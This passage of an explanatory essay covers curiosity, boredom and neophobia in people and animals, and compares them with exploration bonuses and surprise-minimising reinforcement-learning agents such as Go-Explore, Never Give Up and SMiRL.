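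The result fits the finding that people are most curious about trivia when they are moderately confident of the answer. But nobody measured what Upworthy's readers knew, and other features of a headline also affect clicks. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) found that simpler headlines did slightly better in 22,664 Upworthy experiments. *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) found that industry advice and earlier research don't always predict even the direction of such effects.

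Clickbait is a poor match for the noisy TV because reading the article removes the uncertainty the headline created. Readers can also learn that a publisher's articles tend to disappoint. The experiments counted single clicks, so they can't show whether the same people came back.

### Shocks, scraping nails and insects

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) tested curiosity in a setting with no money, approval or interesting content to gain. In the first experiment, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, supposedly left over from another study, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. For half the students, red stickers marked the five pens that would shock and green stickers the five that wouldn't. The others saw ten yellow stickers and knew only that some pens had batteries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even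 Painful, Outcomes* reports that students who saw yellow stickers clicked about five pens on average, while those who knew which pens would shock clicked about one green pen and two red ones.

In another experiment, people could click 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played a sound. Some buttons were labelled as running water and some as fingernails on a chalkboard, while those with a question mark were equally likely to play either. People with mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, compared with 28 for people with mostly labelled ones. They also reported being less happy, so the sounds themselves probably weren't the reward.

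Each new question-mark button was a coin toss, like lever B, and the information had no apparent use. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people want to resolve uncertainty whatever the consequences. But in an online experiment with hidden pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and other bugs, people revealed fewer pictures if they first had to predict how they would feel.

The students had little else to do while they waited, so boredom may have contributed. The first group's preference for red pens also suggests some interest in the shock itself, even when people knew it was coming. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022) supports this reading. Its participants could give themselves four types of shock, one of them of random strength, and showed no clear preference for the random one. Most tried all four, and many said they were curious. Fewer people shocked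 themselves in the study where they had sampled each strength beforehand, which is consistent with the attraction fading with learning. Hsee and Ruan's experiments each lasted a single session, so they don't show that people would return to the pens or the buttons day after day.

### The cases against the conditions

| Case | Unlearnable outcomes? | No other reward? | Do people keep coming back? | Rival explanations |
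|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | Yes, apart from the odds | No, they pay money | Yes, some compulsively | Hope of winning, loss-chasing, imagined skill |
| Posting | Partly learnable | No, it earns approval | Yes | Social reward, habit |
| Scrolling | Partly learnable | No, posts can be useful or enjoyable | Yes | Enjoyment, social reward, habit |
| Clickbait | No, a click usually gives the answer | No, the article may be worth reading | Not measured | Simple or negative wording, interest in the story |
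| Pens and buttons | Yes, for each new one | Apparently | Only within a session | Boredom, interest in the sensation |

Habit is particularly hard to separate from curiosity in scrolling, because both could keep a person going through dull material. A variation on the coloured stickers might help, in which a platform shows some users a list of the next 20 posts and gives others the same posts without the list. If uncertainty about what comes next keeps people scrolling, those with the list should stop sooner, whereas if only habit does, both groups should scroll about equally far.

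## Boredom and the satiation of curiosity

Everyday speech doesn't always distinguish boredom from habituation and satiation. *Habituation* is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. People stop noticing a ticking clock, and a sea slug withdraws its gill less with each harmless touch. *Satiation* is the decline of interest in something as it becomes familiar or learned, as when a reader who knows who committed the murder doesn't want to reread the last chapter. *Boredom* is an unpleasant state that pushes a person or animal towards something else, so a person who swipes from one video to the next may be bored rather than curious.

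Satiation need not be unpleasant, since a reader whose curiosity is satisfied may close the book contentedly and go to sleep. Boredom can also occur without satiation. A student at a lecture in a language she doesn't know can be bored within minutes, although she has learned nothing.

### How bored people and mink behave

Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just Think*, left people alone for 15 minutes with their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock they had all tried beforehand. The analysis covered 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid another shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times. Because they already knew how the shock felt, curiosity about it is a weaker explanation than it was for the students with the unlabelled pens. But the experiment doesn't show whether they wanted a change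 from having nothing to do or from their thoughts.

Animals can't report boredom, so Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, predicted how bored animals would behave. They reasoned that an apathetic animal should lose interest in everything, a depressed one should lose interest in pleasant things, and a bored one should take more interest in almost anything. They offered mink items ranging from treats to the leather gloves that handlers wear to catch them. Mink from bare cages approached all kinds of items sooner than mink whose cages had pools and objects to play with, and ate more of the treats. This matches their prediction for boredom, although it can't establish that the mink felt bad.

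Neither experiment varied how much there was to learn. The three experiments in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) did. People reported more boredom when a task offered little useful information, and greater boredom went with more exploration. The second finding is a correlation, so boredom may not have caused the exploration. If the first finding holds generally, people should eventually tire of both levers, whereas an agent's surprise bonus would fade only for lever A.

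### Boredom as the cost of staying

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2022), in *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs*, propose that boredom and mental fatigue signal opportunity costs, meaning the value of what one could be doing instead. In their account, boredom signals the value of exploring elsewhere, and mental fatigue signals the value of pausing to think, which can improve later decisions. Someone learning four new words a minute from a list should therefore be restless if another list would teach her six, but should carry on if every other list would teach her two, even though she is equally satiated with the first list in both cases.

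The theory is harder to apply to the mink. A mink in a bare cage has nothing better to do, so it should lose almost nothing by being idle. Agrawal and colleagues could reply that exploring has value because the animal doesn't know what it will find, but after months in the same cage that value should be very low. Perhaps mink inherit an expectation that something new is usually within reach, as it is in the wild.

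Boredom can also lead people to do things that make it worse. Tam and Inzlicht (2024), in *Fast-forward to boredom*, report seven experiments with 1,223 people. Bored participants switched between videos more, and people expected switching to relieve boredom. In one experiment, people spent ten minutes either watching a single video or moving freely among several shorter ones, and those who could switch ended up more bored. The results were less conclusive with online articles and with participants from outside the university. Opportunity cost could explain the increase in boredom, since having other videos available would raise the standard the current one has to meet. But switching also reduced attention and made the viewing feel less meaningful, so it may instead have kept people from becoming absorbed.

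### Infants who look away when learning slows

A study of infants suggests how a learner might set such a standard. *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, by Francesco Poli of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, reports tests of 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2026). The infants watched coloured shapes appear on a screen in positions that followed learnable patterns, according to the news site Infobae. An infant looked away when its rate of learning fell below its own average.

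This agrees with *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, an earlier paper by Poli, Serino and colleagues that compared infants' looking with the calculations of an ideal learner. As Altmann (2024) notes, learning progress predicted when infants looked away better than either predictability or surprise alone. It is less clear whether infants learn better when they choose for themselves. In *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for this benefit at 20 to 23 months and did not find it.

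In the 2026 study, Poli's team then trained thousands of artificial neural networks on 20 tasks. The curious networks changed task whenever their learning fell below a threshold, while the others changed at random. All of them mastered the 20 tasks, but the curious ones did better on new tasks. The team also laid the networks out in a virtual three-dimensional space and penalised long connections, because long nerve fibres use a lot of a brain's resources. The penalty alone produced no particularly complex structure. Combined with curiosity, it produced densely connected modules with links between them. The number of connections in these networks first rose and then fell, much as it does in a child's brain.

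Poli's team matched this rise and fall to a typical human profile and gave each network a simulated age. The curious networks reached about 20 years and the others about 9. Alireza Modirshanechi, whose maze experiment favoured novelty over information gain in adults, told reporters that someone should test whether the other networks would reach the same age with much longer training. Poli thinks this unlikely because both groups did equally well on the training tasks. However, equal scores don't rule out slower structural changes that continue after the scores level off.

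The comparison also does not show which part of the rule helped. A network that leaves a task when learning slows divides its time among tasks differently from one that leaves at random, and this could matter as much as the moment of leaving. Bownds adds that a network can reproduce a few summary features of a brain without having developed as an infant's brain does.

### What 10,000 visits add up to

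In most agents, the closest equivalent to satiation is the fall in the bonus as the agent revisits a place. The total reward the agent receives as the bonus falls differs greatly between formulas. The table below shows this total for four bonuses over 10,000 visits, with the lamp lit on exactly half of lever B's pulls.

| Bonus | First 100 visits | All 10,000 visits | Final visit |
|---|---|---|---|
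| 1/N | 5.2 | 9.8 | 0.0001 |
| 1/√N | 18.6 | 198.5 | 0.01 |
| Surprise at lever A (bits) | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0.00014 |
| Surprise at lever B (bits) | 103 | 10,006 | 1 |

The agent collects more than half of the 1/N total in the first 100 visits. Doubling that total would take about 180 million visits, while doubling the 1/√N total would take about 40,000. Only about six of lever B's 10,006 bits come from the learner's initial ignorance of the odds. Bits and count bonuses have different units, so their relative size depends on β, but no constant β can make lever B's bonus fade.

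### Places the agent abandons

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call intrinsic reward a "consumable resource" and describe a problem they name *detachment*, in which an agent uses up the reward along a route and may not return to the unexplored area beyond it. Suppose the agent starts every game between a west maze and an east maze. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of it. The rest of the west maze would still earn it large bonuses, but the route there would earn almost none because the agent has already explored it. The agent may also have forgotten the route, since a neural network tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

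An agent that still knows the route can fail to complete it because most learning methods keep adding random actions. This is called *derailment*. If a route takes 100 exact moves and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it in about one attempt in 170.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping a record of promising places and returning to them before it explores:

1. The program stores the situations it has reached in an archive, with the actions that led to each. It shrinks every game image to 11 × 8 grey pixels and treats images that then look identical as one "cell".
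2. It picks a cell, with a preference for those that seem promising, such as ones it has rarely visited.
3. It returns there without trying anything new, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
4. It explores from that point with random actions and adds any new cells to the archive.

Afterwards, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes under less predictable conditions. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the resulting agents averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, about four times the previous best, and 6,954 on *Pitfall!*, slightly more than the average human player.

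The 2020 paper also includes a more direct comparison with a bonus. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for success. An agent with a count-based bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore, but never earned the reward. It received bonuses for touching the object but still didn't learn to grasp it reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure to derailment, so this result provides little evidence about detachment, which they illustrate with the hypothetical mazes. Go-Explore also has the large advantage of restoring saved states, which no animal or physical robot can do.

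In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested one part of the method, which is exploring further after reaching a goal. They compared agents that set their own goals with and without this step, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In grid mazes and simulated control tasks, agents that kept exploring from the goal reached more diverse states and performed better. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the archive or on saved states.

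### Bonuses that last too long

A bonus that never fades could avoid detachment, but the agent might then neglect its task. If lever B is in the first of the ten rooms, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1 per bit, receiving one bit on every step forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The vault is worth only 0.39 from there, even if the agent knows every door, so the best policy for the combined reward is to stay and pull the lever.

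Fading bonuses can also distract an agent, because everything is new at the start of training. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that random network distillation helped greatly in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* but did substantially worse than extrinsic reward alone in *James Bond*. An agent mostly wastes time by seeking novelty when points are easy to find.

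Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, use a bonus that recovers at the start of each episode (one run of the game). The agent keeps a memory of the places it has visited during the episode, and the program empties this memory when the next one begins. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n counts similar places in that memory. A second factor, based on random network distillation, multiplies the bonus by up to 5 for places that are unfamiliar across all episodes so far. This factor falls as the places become familiar, but never below 1.

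If the 10,000 visits came in 1,000 episodes of ten visits each, and the count restarted every episode, a 1/√n bonus would add up to about 5,000 instead of 200. The agent would earn a bonus again in the known half of the west maze in every game, which gives it a reason to pass through to the unknown half. Ecoffet and colleagues objected in 2019 that restoring bonuses slowly could make the same fruitless cycle repeat forever. Resetting the count at the start of each game avoids some of this because the whole route regains its value at once, but the agent must still be able to follow the route.

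Because the bonus never disappears, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues train one network to follow many policies, each with its own β, the weight given to the bonus. One policy has β = 0 and pursues only the game's score, so the designer can switch curiosity off after training. The agent averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*. Ecoffet and colleagues count only tests in which the game sometimes repeats the player's last action, and by that standard no algorithm before theirs had scored any points in the game.

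Chen and colleagues adjust the weight during training instead. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on the combined reward and another on extrinsic reward alone. The first policy's reward is

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{ext}} + r_t^{\text{int}}$$

The program periodically estimates which policy earns more extrinsic reward. α rises when the curious policy earns less, which reduces the relative weight of the bonus, and falls when the curious policy earns more. At α = 9, a point from the game counts ten times as much as it does at α = 0. EIPO matched the better of the two simpler methods in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *James Bond*, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. The comparison between policies is approximate because it uses one policy's experience to evaluate the other and assumes that the two behave similarly.

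### Comparing an activity with its alternatives

A bonus based on visit counts fades as the agent revisits a place, regardless of how interesting other places are. On the opportunity-cost account, boredom also depends on the alternatives. An agent does compare places indirectly, because its learning rule estimates the future reward from each, including bonuses, but these estimates can be badly out of date for places it no longer visits. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to this problem and to forgetting.

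Some methods explicitly determine how much an agent explores. EIPO does so by comparing a curious policy with an incurious one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes Agent57, a successor to Never Give Up whose "meta-controller" chooses among policies ranging from very exploratory to purely exploitative. Neither method compares how much the agent would learn per minute in another maze with how much it learns in the current one.

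The infants' rule comes closer to addressing that question, because an average over past activities roughly estimates what the next one will offer. It resembles the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. In that theorem, an animal feeding on scattered patches does best to leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to the average for the whole area, including travel time. If food is scarce everywhere, the average is low and the animal should stay longer. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust in this way, so a network using one could leave a slow task even when all the others were slower.

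Agents and animals also differ when nothing interesting is left. The mink in bare cages became more willing to approach almost anything, even the gloves. An agent whose bonuses have all faded has no similar drive to seek stimulation, and its exploration becomes undirected again, as Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out.

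## The dark room: agents that minimise surprise

The free-energy principle, an influential theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from nearly the opposite idea to an exploration bonus. It holds that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. A human body will probably last at 37°C but not at 45°C, so people are usually found in the states in which they can survive. Friston sums up the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer" in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), where he speaks as the physicist in a conversation with an information theorist and a philosopher.

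The organism can't directly calculate the surprise of a sensation o, −log p(o), because it would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation. Free energy is a quantity that it can calculate and that is never lower than the surprise:

$$F = -\log p(o) + D_{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)$$

The second term measures how much the organism's beliefs q(s) about the hidden causes s differ from those that Bayes' theorem would give. Perception lowers free energy by improving the beliefs, and action lowers it by changing the sensations. Someone who feels a draught can work out that a window is open and then close it.

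### The objection and Friston's reply

The dark-room problem is an argument against the principle:

1. Organisms act only to minimise their average surprise.
2. Nothing changes in a dark, silent, empty room, so it holds almost no surprise.
3. An organism that can reach such a room should therefore go in and stay there.
4. People and most other animals do nothing of the kind.

Friston rejects the second premise. Sensations in a dark room have low entropy, but surprise also depends on what the organism's model predicts. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of one third. Each dark moment then carries 1.58 bits of surprise and each light moment 0.58, so the animal should leave. A creature that evolved in caves would expect darkness and stay, as cave-dwelling species do.

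This works only if experience doesn't override the expectation. If the animal estimated the probability of darkness the way the learner at the two levers estimated the probability of light, 100 dark moments in a row would reduce the surprise to 0.014 bits, and the animal would have no reason to leave.

Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, worries that any behaviour would minimise surprise given the right probabilities. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, each with a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view. The second expects blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off and stops in front of a tartan flag. The fourth infers that an elephant is on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot whose model had the lowest average surprise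 in that environment. Clark, the philosopher, doubts that this would single out one solution, since a wood supports many kinds of animal.

### Can expectations replace desires?

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They point out that on such a theory hunger is no reason to leave the room, because it is easy to predict. They accept that people would leave if they predicted that they don't linger in dark rooms, but argue that this kind of explanation would fit any behaviour. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

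Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this explanation was either false or so broad that it fit any behaviour and therefore explained nothing.

It is also unclear why a failed prediction should lead to action rather than to a revised prediction. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can remove the error by drinking or by predicting that she won't. A fixed prediction that she always drinks when thirsty would rule out the second option, but it would also prevent her from refusing water during a religious fast, as some people do.

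In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that organisms make optimistic predictions, such as having enough blood sugar even during a famine, and hold them with varying confidence, or *precision*. An organism acts to fulfil its precise predictions and revises imprecise ones to fit the evidence. A hunger striker's political expectation temporarily has more precision than their expectation of food. Placebo experiments offer some independent support, since people's relief varied when experimenters changed how confidently they expected it. But without a similar measurement for the hunger striker, an observer could only infer the precision from the strike itself.

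Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", where an intravenous drip and a thermostat meet every bodily expectation. They think most people would still leave. People might leave because they optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes, but those predictions count as optimistic only because people want these things, so the theory that agents minimise surprise would still rely on desires.

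Their better argument concerns pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash with her. If predictions worked as goals, the expectation should make her drink more. Appealing to precision doesn't obviously answer this, because she may be very confident that she will drink too much. Van de Cruys and colleagues tie action to precise predictions about bodily movement, which might exclude a general forecast about the evening. They would still have to explain why she predicts the movements involved in leaving cash at home.

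### Three rooms

Expecting light and food could explain why an animal leaves the dark room without explaining why it explores once outside. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats these as separate questions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) address exploration in *Curious Inferences*, the other published reply to Sun and Firestone. They argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long period has to learn about the world, even if learning is surprising at first.

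Three rooms can test this. The first is dark and always gives the same observation. The second has a television that shows one of eight equally likely pictures each time, so the surprise is always 3 bits. The third shows a repeating cycle of eight pictures, each chosen at random from the same eight, so a picture may appear more than once in the cycle. The agent knows how each room works but has not yet seen the cycle. The table gives totals in bits for 100 observations in each room.

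| Room | Surprise, first 8 | Surprise, next 92 | Information gain, first 8 | Information gain, next 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television | 24 | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

An agent that minimises surprise picks the dark room. An agent that maximises surprise is indifferent between the television and the pattern for the first eight observations, then always prefers the television. An agent that seeks information gain picks the pattern until it has learned the cycle, after which it can gain no more information from any room.

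A longer horizon doesn't change the first agent's choice. The dark room produces no surprise over 100 observations or a million, while the pattern produces 24 bits in total in either case. Learning the cycle would reduce surprise only if something might later force the agent out of the dark. Seth and colleagues' argument is therefore plausible for an animal that has to go out to find food, but minimising total surprise does not by itself make an agent curious.

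Sun and Firestone complain that "long" is undefined, and that people also do things even when they have nothing left to learn from them, such as replaying a favourite song. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller-coasters or poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models rather than a testable hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still test the claim that the framework accounts for everything in the mind.

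### Expected free energy

The models that Seth and colleagues have in mind choose actions by *expected free energy*. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give it for a single action a as

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p^*(o')\big] \;-\; I(s';\,o'\mid a)$$

and the agent prefers actions with a low G. The distribution p\* describes its preferences by giving high probability to the observations it wants, such as food. The first term is therefore the expected surprise relative to those preferences. The second subtracts the information that the next observation o′ should give about the hidden state s′, and this is the term that makes the agent explore. It equals the entropy of the predicted observation minus *ambiguity*, the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state. For the television, both are 3 bits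 and cancel out.

The table below gives G in bits for three agents that differ only in how much they prefer darkness. Each likes all eight pictures equally, and the unknown cycle counts as part of the hidden state.

| Preferred probability of darkness | Dark room | Television | Pattern, first cycle | Pattern, once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9, the same as each picture | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0.17 | 3.17 |
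| 0.92 | 0.12 | 6.64 | 3.64 | 6.64 |
| 0.04 | 4.64 | 3.06 | 0.06 | 3.06 |

The agent with no preference goes to the pattern, learns it and then has no reason to be anywhere in particular. The cave-dweller in the second row stays in the dark because 3 bits of information don't outweigh its aversion to light. The agent in the third row also starts with the pattern, but avoids the dark room even when it has nothing left to learn. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem, because a human doesn't expect to spend long in the dark, although a bat might. That reason involves only the first term. Sun and Firestone's question about where such preferences come from also applies to p\*.

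The second term doesn't always keep the agent from being drawn to the television either. The scores above treat the choice of picture as noise in the observation. If the agent's model instead treats the current picture as a hidden state of the television, seeing it removes 3 bits of uncertainty about that state every time, and the television stays as attractive as a pattern the agent hasn't yet learned. Some models add a term for information about the model's parameters, which is closer to information gain about how the world works, but Sweeney and colleagues leave it out.

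### Agents that keep things predictable

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent that minimises surprise and has no other goal. They argue that the real world disturbs an agent constantly, so keeping things predictable takes skill. Their method has three steps:

1. In each episode, the program fits a simple probability model to the states the agent has visited so far.
2. After every action, the agent receives log p(s) as its reward, where p(s) is the model's probability for the new state s.
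3. The program adds the new state to the model and passes the model's parameters to the policy, so the agent can take into account how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

Because p(s) doesn't depend on the agent's last action, this reward penalises novelty more than surprise in the sense used so far. In the third room, it would still penalise the agent for seeing the changing pictures, even after the agent could predict every one of them.

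Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL on video games and a simulated humanoid. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues later compared a surprise-minimising agent with a surprise-maximising one. They tested both in two simpler worlds, one full of randomly moving butterflies and the other a maze where nothing moved.

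| Environment | Minimising surprise | Seeking surprise or novelty |
|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | Near-perfect play, no deaths | Varied piles of blocks, falling scores |
| *Doom*, with enemies throwing fireballs | Dodges the fireballs | Does worse as training goes on |
| Humanoid sliding towards a cliff | Braces itself at the edge | Jumps off |
| Butterflies | Catches them | Avoids them |
| Maze where nothing moves | Stands still | Reaches the goal |

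Minimising surprise helped in environments that grew more disordered unless the agent acted. In *Tetris*, a full board is an unusual state, so clearing rows keeps the board familiar. SMiRL played the game as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Similarly, catching a butterfly stops it from turning up in new places. In the maze, where nothing moved on its own, the surprise minimiser settled into a predictable state, the equivalent of staying in a dark room.

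Berseth and colleagues chose environments for their instability, and expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. They measured instability by comparing the entropy of the states each agent visited with that of an agent acting at random. In *Tetris*, SMiRL lowered this entropy by 11.9 on their scale, while random network distillation raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, SMiRL lowered it by 2.9 and random network distillation raised it by 17.2.

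SMiRL can also reward an agent for accepting surprise now to avoid it later. In a haunted-house maze, enemies pursued the agent everywhere except in a safe room, which it could reach only through doors that moved between episodes. The agent didn't explore enough to find the room with SMiRL alone, but when a count bonus was added, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less afterwards. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's walk on a treadmill, but didn't help at the cliff, where SMiRL already found a good strategy.

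Another experiment resembles Friston's reply to the dark-room problem. Berseth and colleagues initialised the probability model with a picture of the *Tetris* board they wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to match. An expectation can evidently serve as a goal. But the researchers supplied this expectation, so the result doesn't explain how an animal would acquire its own.

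Surprise minimisation can also steady an agent that has another task. In the energy-pricing simulations in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), the SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, made energy use more consistent. Robots that have to find things out before they can act benefit from curiosity instead. *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reports results by Tinker and colleagues for robots that followed instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Over 60,000 rounds of training, robots with a curiosity reward learned significantly faster than robots without one, especially when they had to identify an object, go to it and push it the right way. This comparison doesn't show that one kind of curiosity works better than another.

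### Combining the two drives

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) gave one agent two policies that take turns. During its turn, the Control policy receives a reward of log p(o) for each observation, much as in SMiRL. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's total, so it does best by leaving the agent somewhere that Control can't quickly make predictable. In one example, Control learns to pick up a key and lock the door to a room of randomly moving objects before Explore can take the agent inside.

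This arrangement makes a television less rewarding for Explore, which gains nothing from it if Control can walk away. By contrast, Fickinger and colleagues show that an agent that only maximises the entropy of its observations would visit each state in proportion to e^h, where h is the entropy of what it observes there in natural-log units. With only the dark room and the eight-picture television to choose from, it would spend eight ninths of its time at the television. The proof that Explore and Control will together cover all the underlying states assumes that Control can reach enough quiet states. In experiments, the pair explored more effectively than SMiRL and random network distillation, although Hugessen and colleagues note that training two opponents can be unstable.

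Hugessen and colleagues instead let a single agent choose before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It treats the choice as two slot machines and scores each episode by

$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

where H is the entropy of the states visited by the agent or by one acting at random. A large change in either direction counts as evidence of control. The agent learned to maximise surprise in the still maze, where it consistently found the goal. The score is less informative when both directions are equally easy. On a small butterfly map, catching butterflies and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount, even though only catching them was the task.

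A television with a remote control could also mislead this agent. By changing channels constantly, the agent could raise its entropy well above that of an agent pressing buttons at random, and the score would then favour continuing to maximise surprise.

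## Fear of the new and the balance of curiosity against danger

An agent that minimises surprise avoids unfamiliar places because it can't predict them. Animals have a more pressing reason to be careful, because something there may kill them. *Neophobia* is the avoidance of unfamiliar objects, foods or places, and *neophilia* is attraction to them. The exploration bonuses described so far reproduce neophilia but not neophobia.

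### Drawn and afraid at once

In 2001, the ornithologists Russell Greenberg and Claudia Mettke-Hofmann argued that neophobia and neophilia are separate tendencies with separate drawbacks and benefits, rather than opposite ends of one scale. On this view, a bolder animal is not necessarily a more curious one. Avoiding new things protects an animal from poison and predators, while investigating them can reveal food and shelter. An animal that faces many dangers and a changing food supply may need both tendencies to be strong.

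Wild rats eagerly explore new surroundings but are wary of new objects and eat little of an unfamiliar food, according to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a rat stretches its neck towards the food, inspects it with its whiskers, sniffs, takes a small sample and moves away. If nothing bad happens, the rat eats more later. If the food makes the rat ill within about six hours, the rat avoids that food from then on. Poisoned bait often fails for this reason, because a rat that survives a nibble will refuse the rest.

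Evidence from birds is mixed on whether neophobia and curiosity are opposite ends of a single scale. *Exploration and curiosity in birds* summarises experiments with reed warblers and other species, which suggest that neophobia, curiosity and the length and intensity of exploration vary independently. But Mettke-Hofmann, Ebert and colleagues (2005) found that Sardinian warblers were both less neophobic and more exploratory than garden warblers, as a single scale would predict. This doesn't settle the question, because two species can differ in both respects for unrelated reasons. Age complicates it further, because young songbirds often go through a period of intense interest in objects and become neophobic as adults, as Greenberg (1999) describes in *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*.

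The largest comparison measured neophobia, the fear of new things, but not curiosity. Miller, Slipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, timed how long 1,439 birds of 136 species took to touch a favourite food, with and without an unfamiliar object beside it. University of Exeter's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia* reports that grebes and flamingos hesitated most and that falcons and pheasants were among the quickest. Specialised diets and migration both predicted neophobia. Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013), in *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, had also found migratory blackbirds more neophobic than their resident relatives. The feeding test gives the same score to a bird that stops to inspect the object as to one that is afraid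 of it.

### Two explanations for a peak in the middle

Daniel Berlyne combined attraction and aversion in a diagram called the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who in the 1870s drew a similar curve of how pleasant a sensation is as it grows stronger. Berlyne's horizontal axis is "arousal potential", which rises with novelty, complexity and intensity. A rewarding response starts at low levels and soon flattens out. An aversive response starts at higher levels and grows larger. The animal's overall response is the rewarding response minus the aversive one.

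Berlyne's curves were hypothetical, but two S-shaped functions with made-up numbers reproduce their form:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-3)}} - \frac{2}{1+e^{-(x-6)}}$$

Here H is close to zero for something completely familiar (x = 0), peaks at 0.49 near x = 4, turns negative just before x = 6 and falls to −0.96 at x = 10. In a more fearful animal, whose aversive response starts one unit earlier, the peak drops to 0.27 and moves to about x = 3.2.

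Learning progress also peaks at intermediate difficulty, but without any fear, because it is close to zero for both familiar things and very difficult ones. An animal motivated by learning progress should therefore be indifferent to very difficult things, whereas Berlyne's theory predicts that it should want to get away from them. The infants and macaques that looked away from very surprising events could have been either indifferent or trying to get away.

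An experimenter could separate the accounts with two displays that are equally unfamiliar, complex and intense, only one of which follows a learnable pattern. On Berlyne's account, they should be equally attractive at first. If learning progress matters, the animal should come to prefer the patterned display as it starts to predict the pattern. The experimenter could then show the same displays in a place that smells of a predator. If fear matters, the animal's preference should shift towards milder novelty even when it is learning just as fast. Both effects might well appear, since an animal could have both motives.

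### The price of a mistake

Suppose exploring brings a gain g, but with probability p it ends in a mistake that costs the animal a future worth V. Exploring pays only if

$$g > pV$$

If exploring offers a gain g of 1 and risks a loss V of 100, it is worthwhile only when the probability of that loss, p, is below 1%. A standard intrinsic-reward bonus supplies something like g but doesn't account for p or V. For example, the 1/√N bonus, where N is the number of visits to a state, is 1 for a first visit to either a meadow or the bottom of a cliff.

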